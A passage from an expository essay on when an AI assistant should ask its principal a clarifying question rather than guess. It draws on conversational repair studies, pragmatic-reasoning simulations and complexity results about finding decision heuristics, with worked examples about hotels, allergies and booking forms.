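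$$\frac{1}{1 + \tfrac13} = \frac34.$$

A literal listener can instead ask "Which one?" and get the right hotel every time, but this makes the conversation two turns longer. If the penalty for those turns is 0.10 in total, asking is worth 0.90, compared with 0.75 for the pragmatic guess. If the penalty were 0.30, asking would be worth 0.70, less than the pragmatic guess.

Pragmatic reasoning takes more computation than literal interpretation because the listener must also consider what else the speaker could have said. With 1,000 hotels and 1,000 possible messages, a literal listener checks the message it received against each hotel, which takes 1,000 checks, while a pragmatic listener checks every possible message against every hotel, which takes a million. If a message can mention any combination of 20 features, there are over a million possible messages. *Communicating with Speakers and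 Listeners of Different Pragmatic Levels* (2024), which studies pragmatic agents in a small artificial world, acknowledges that reasoning about every possible utterance is intractable with larger vocabularies.

Van Arkel and colleagues compared the agents' success, computation and length of conversation, using both simulations and complexity analysis. They found that a simple repair mechanism can make agents more efficient than pragmatic ones. It reduces the computation they need but makes their conversations longer. (*Mm, Wat?* (2025) cites the study as showing that repair reduces the cost of interaction as well, but van Arkel and colleagues report the opposite.)

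They also found that efficiency depends heavily on the exact mechanism. For instance, in the hotel example, if the listener says only "Huh?" and the speaker repeats "near the station", the conversation gets longer and the listener learns nothing. If a pragmatic listener asks whenever there is any doubt, it will ask even when it is 99% sure, incurring a penalty of 0.10 to avoid an expected loss of 0.01. The study supports having some way to ask, but a designer can't assume that every rule for asking will be an improvement.

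The study also doesn't show that agents should ask instead of reasoning about each other. *The treachery of words*, a thesis on similar agents, reports simulations in which pragmatic reasoning alone explained much of the agents' success.

### How people ask for clarification

People often use this kind of repair. In *Universal Principles in the Repair of Communication Problems*, Dingemanse, Roberts and colleagues (2015) studied informal conversations among family and friends in 12 languages, including Argentine Sign Language, from eight language families. In 48.5 hours of conversation, listeners signalled a problem 2,053 times, or about once every 1.4 minutes.

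All 12 languages have the same three basic ways to ask for clarification. A listener can signal a problem without saying what it is ("Huh?"), ask about one part of what the speaker said ("Who?"), or suggest an interpretation for the speaker to confirm ("She had a boy?"). "Huh?" is the easiest for the listener but leaves most of the work to the speaker. Dingemanse and colleagues found that people generally ask the most specific question they can, which reduces their combined effort. On average, the question and the reply together are no longer than the original remark.

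Simple features of the situation predict which kind of question listeners ask about a remark. In ordinary conditions, an estimated 39% of the questions are open ones like "Huh?". This rises to 78% when there is noise during the remark, and to 76% when the listener is busy with something else. If an open question doesn't solve the problem, the next question is open only about 17% of the time. These patterns suggest that people may be able to choose between kinds of question without much calculation. But the study examined only cases where someone asked, so it doesn't show how people decide whether to ask.

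Every language has these questions, but that doesn't prove that people are born with a rule for asking them. Speakers everywhere face similar problems, such as noise and divided attention, so similar solutions could have developed separately in different languages. Dingemanse, Francisco Torreira and N. J. Enfield proposed this explanation in 2013 for why words like "huh?" sound alike in unrelated languages, and argued that "huh?" is a word that children have to learn.

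The habit of repairing misunderstandings also seems to weaken in the conditions where people use software assistants. *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* (2026) cites a 2016 finding by Corti and Gillespie that people asked for clarification less often when they communicated through a text interface, and less often still when they knew that a computer had produced the words. *Conversational repairs on Reddit* found that people on the discussion site often start repairs but many remain unfinished. A designer who copies the human system should therefore not assume that principals will help repair misunderstandings.

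### Finding good rules can be hard too

Some cognitive scientists say that people act "as if" they had computed the best decision, although they use a heuristic. Iris van Rooij, Cory Wright and colleagues object that a heuristic doesn't make an intractable problem tractable. Unless P = NP, a heuristic can be both fast and right only in some cases, as with programs that infer goals by sampling. A complete explanation has to identify those cases. The same applies to an assistant that looks one question ahead. In the example of the two meetings and the river, it never asks, although asking both questions would be best, so it would be wrong to say that it asks whenever asking is worthwhile.

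A second objection concerns where the heuristics come from. Gerd Gigerenzer and colleagues propose that people have an "adaptive toolbox" of simple heuristics that suit their environment. Otworowska, Blokpoel and colleagues analysed this theory in *Demons of Ecological Rationality* (2018). A later paper, *Naturalism, tractability and the adaptive toolbox*, argues that adapting the toolbox would be intractable if the process had to guarantee even minimal rationality.

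Rich and colleagues prove a general version. They start with a set of situations $S$, a function $p$ that turns each situation into what the agent perceives, and a function $m$ that scores actions in each situation from 0 to 1. The task is to find a decision-making system $C$, from a permitted class, whose average score is high enough:

$$\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S} m\big(C(p(s)),\, s\big) \ge v_{\min}.$$

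There may also be a limit on the resources needed to use $C$. For a toolbox, $C$ must be fast and use only a few of the features it perceives. Rich and colleagues prove that finding a suitable toolbox is NP-hard. Finding a suitable resource-rational system, or a suitable mind made up entirely of specialised modules, is also NP-hard.

A simpler example shows why choosing what to look at can be hard. Suppose a designer has 40 cues that might mean the assistant should ask, such as a first visit to a city or a child among the travellers, and wants a rule that checks only five of them. On one past trip, no cues were present, and it was right to act without asking. On every other trip, at least one cue was present, and the assistant should have asked. A five-cue rule can be right about every trip only if each of the other trips has at least one of the five cues, because a trip with none of them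 would match the first trip on every cue the rule checks. Finding such cues is the Hitting Set problem, which is NP-hard. A computer can easily try all 658,008 sets of five cues from 40, but there are more than $10^{139}$ ways to choose 100 cues from 1,000.

Rich and colleagues count the classical ideal of always choosing the best action as tractable to evolve, because a short program can search through every action and situation. However, that program takes far too long to run. Simple rules are fast to use but can be hard to find.

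Rich and colleagues argue that evolution, even if it isn't a deliberate search, is a randomised process and so faces the same computational limits as other methods. But their theorems are worst-case results. They show that no efficient process finds good rules for every possible environment, and the environments in which people and assistants operate may be much easier. Rich and colleagues think the world is probably "friendly" in some way. They would bet that evolution only partly solved the problem of finding good rules and left people able to adjust how they decide.

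Someone who argues from PSPACE-completeness that people must rely on built-in rules can't dismiss the hardness of finding those rules as a worst-case result. PSPACE-completeness is also a worst-case result, so if the worst case doesn't matter, people may not need the rules.

Asking can also make it easy to find a rule that is good enough. If one question always reveals what the principal wants and has a penalty of 0.10, the rule "always ask" scores 0.90 in every situation. A designer who needs an average of only 0.80 can use that rule. It is harder to find a rule that scores higher by asking only when necessary, or one that works when no single question reveals what the principal wants.

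### Learning when to ask

An assistant can learn a rule for when to ask, as the language models trained on simulated conversations did, so its designers don't need to supply a complete one. The learning method is still a rule that the assistant didn't choose, so learning doesn't avoid the regress. But it allows most of the computation to happen before anyone is waiting. A thousand hours of training spread over a million requests averages 3.6 seconds of training per request.

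Agents can also learn to prevent misunderstandings. In *Implicit Repair with Reinforcement Learning in Emergent Communication* (2025), the agent sending a message learns to communicate so that the listener is less likely to need a correction. The paper suggests that in a complex enough environment, agents could learn when to try to prevent a misunderstanding and when to rely on follow-up conversation, but leaves this for future work.

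Learning from recordings of human conversations is less promising. *It Couldn't Help But Overhear* (2024) points out that a model trained this way is like an overhearer, who can't ask what a speaker meant. In the paper's preliminary analysis, people also varied in when they asked for clarification, so a recording of one person's response to an instruction doesn't show that a different response would have been wrong. Training on the results of conversations avoids this problem, but the designer has to specify how bad an unnecessary question is.

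Building in a rule makes the most sense when a mistake would be too serious to learn from. If one principal in 50 has a severe nut allergy, an assistant that learns only from the results of real orders will serve about 50 people before it meets its first case, and it may learn to ask only after harming that person. A designer can instead tell it to ask about allergies before ordering food. This argument supports particular rules about known dangers, but it doesn't show that an assistant needs a built-in rule for every choice between asking and acting. A designer who can simulate a danger realistically may also be able to train the assistant on it safely.

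### Looking one step ahead

With one-step lookahead, the designer fixes the procedure, but the assistant works out each decision for itself. Someone still has to decide how far ahead it looks, and each extra step multiplies the computation. With the same number of options at each step, REVOIR's 25 simulated exchanges would become 625 if it looked two questions ahead and 15,625 if it looked three ahead.

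Looking only one step ahead takes little computation, but it can miss benefits beyond the current task. Suppose the principal asks for "the usual hotel" and the assistant is 92% sure which one that is. Booking it is worth 0.92 and asking first is worth 0.90, so an assistant that looks one step ahead will book. But if the principal will use the same phrase for ten trips and would never mention a mistake, asking once is worth 9.9 in total, compared with 9.2 for guessing every time.

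People do seem to build shared language this way. Two people who repeatedly describe the same things to each other soon settle on shared expressions. *Self-Repair Increases Referential Coordination* (Mills and Redeker, 2023) cites earlier experiments suggesting that asking for clarification helps them do so, and its own study found that correcting their own words helps too.

### Making principals easier to read

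Shared conventions might reduce the need for both questions and reasoning. The philosopher Tadeusz Zawidzki argues that people can understand one another quickly because of "mindshaping", in which imitation, teaching and social norms make people more alike and therefore easier to interpret. *Mindshaping the world can make mindreading tractable* (Zeppi and Blokpoel, 2017) tested this idea against the complexity results for Bayesian inverse planning.

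They matched each possible effect of culture to a feature of the inference problem. Ritual might limit how many actions an observer needs to interpret, and customs might limit how many are available at each step. Habits and codified customs might limit how many goals a person pursues at once. Norms and teaching might make the link between actions and goals less ambiguous. The remaining feature is the number of values that each goal can take. The table shows which combinations make inference fixed-parameter tractable.

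| Features that stay small | Tractable? |
|---|---|
| Observed actions, available actions, goals at once | No |
| Observed actions, available actions, values per goal | No |
| Goals at once, values per goal | Yes |
| Ambiguity, values per goal | Yes |

A principal's wishes can combine in very many ways even if there are few goals or few possible values for each goal. Five goals with four values each give 1,024 combinations, but five goals with 1,000 values each give $10^{15}$, and 40 yes/no goals give about a trillion.

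Both tractable combinations require few values per goal, and Zeppi and Blokpoel found no known form of mindshaping that produces this. Sharing goals isn't enough, because the shared list of possible goals can still be very large. The search behind the low-ambiguity result also requires a high joint probability of the goals and the observed actions, which a custom that makes each action's meaning clear doesn't guarantee.

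An assistant's designer can limit the values directly. A booking form with four room types and three times of day allows only 12 combinations, and the principal's answers settle which one applies. The form is a convention that people learn in a few seconds, and the assistant needs no theory of how they choose. But a principal who wants a room away from the lift can't say so if the form has no box for it, and the completed form won't show the assistant that anything is missing.
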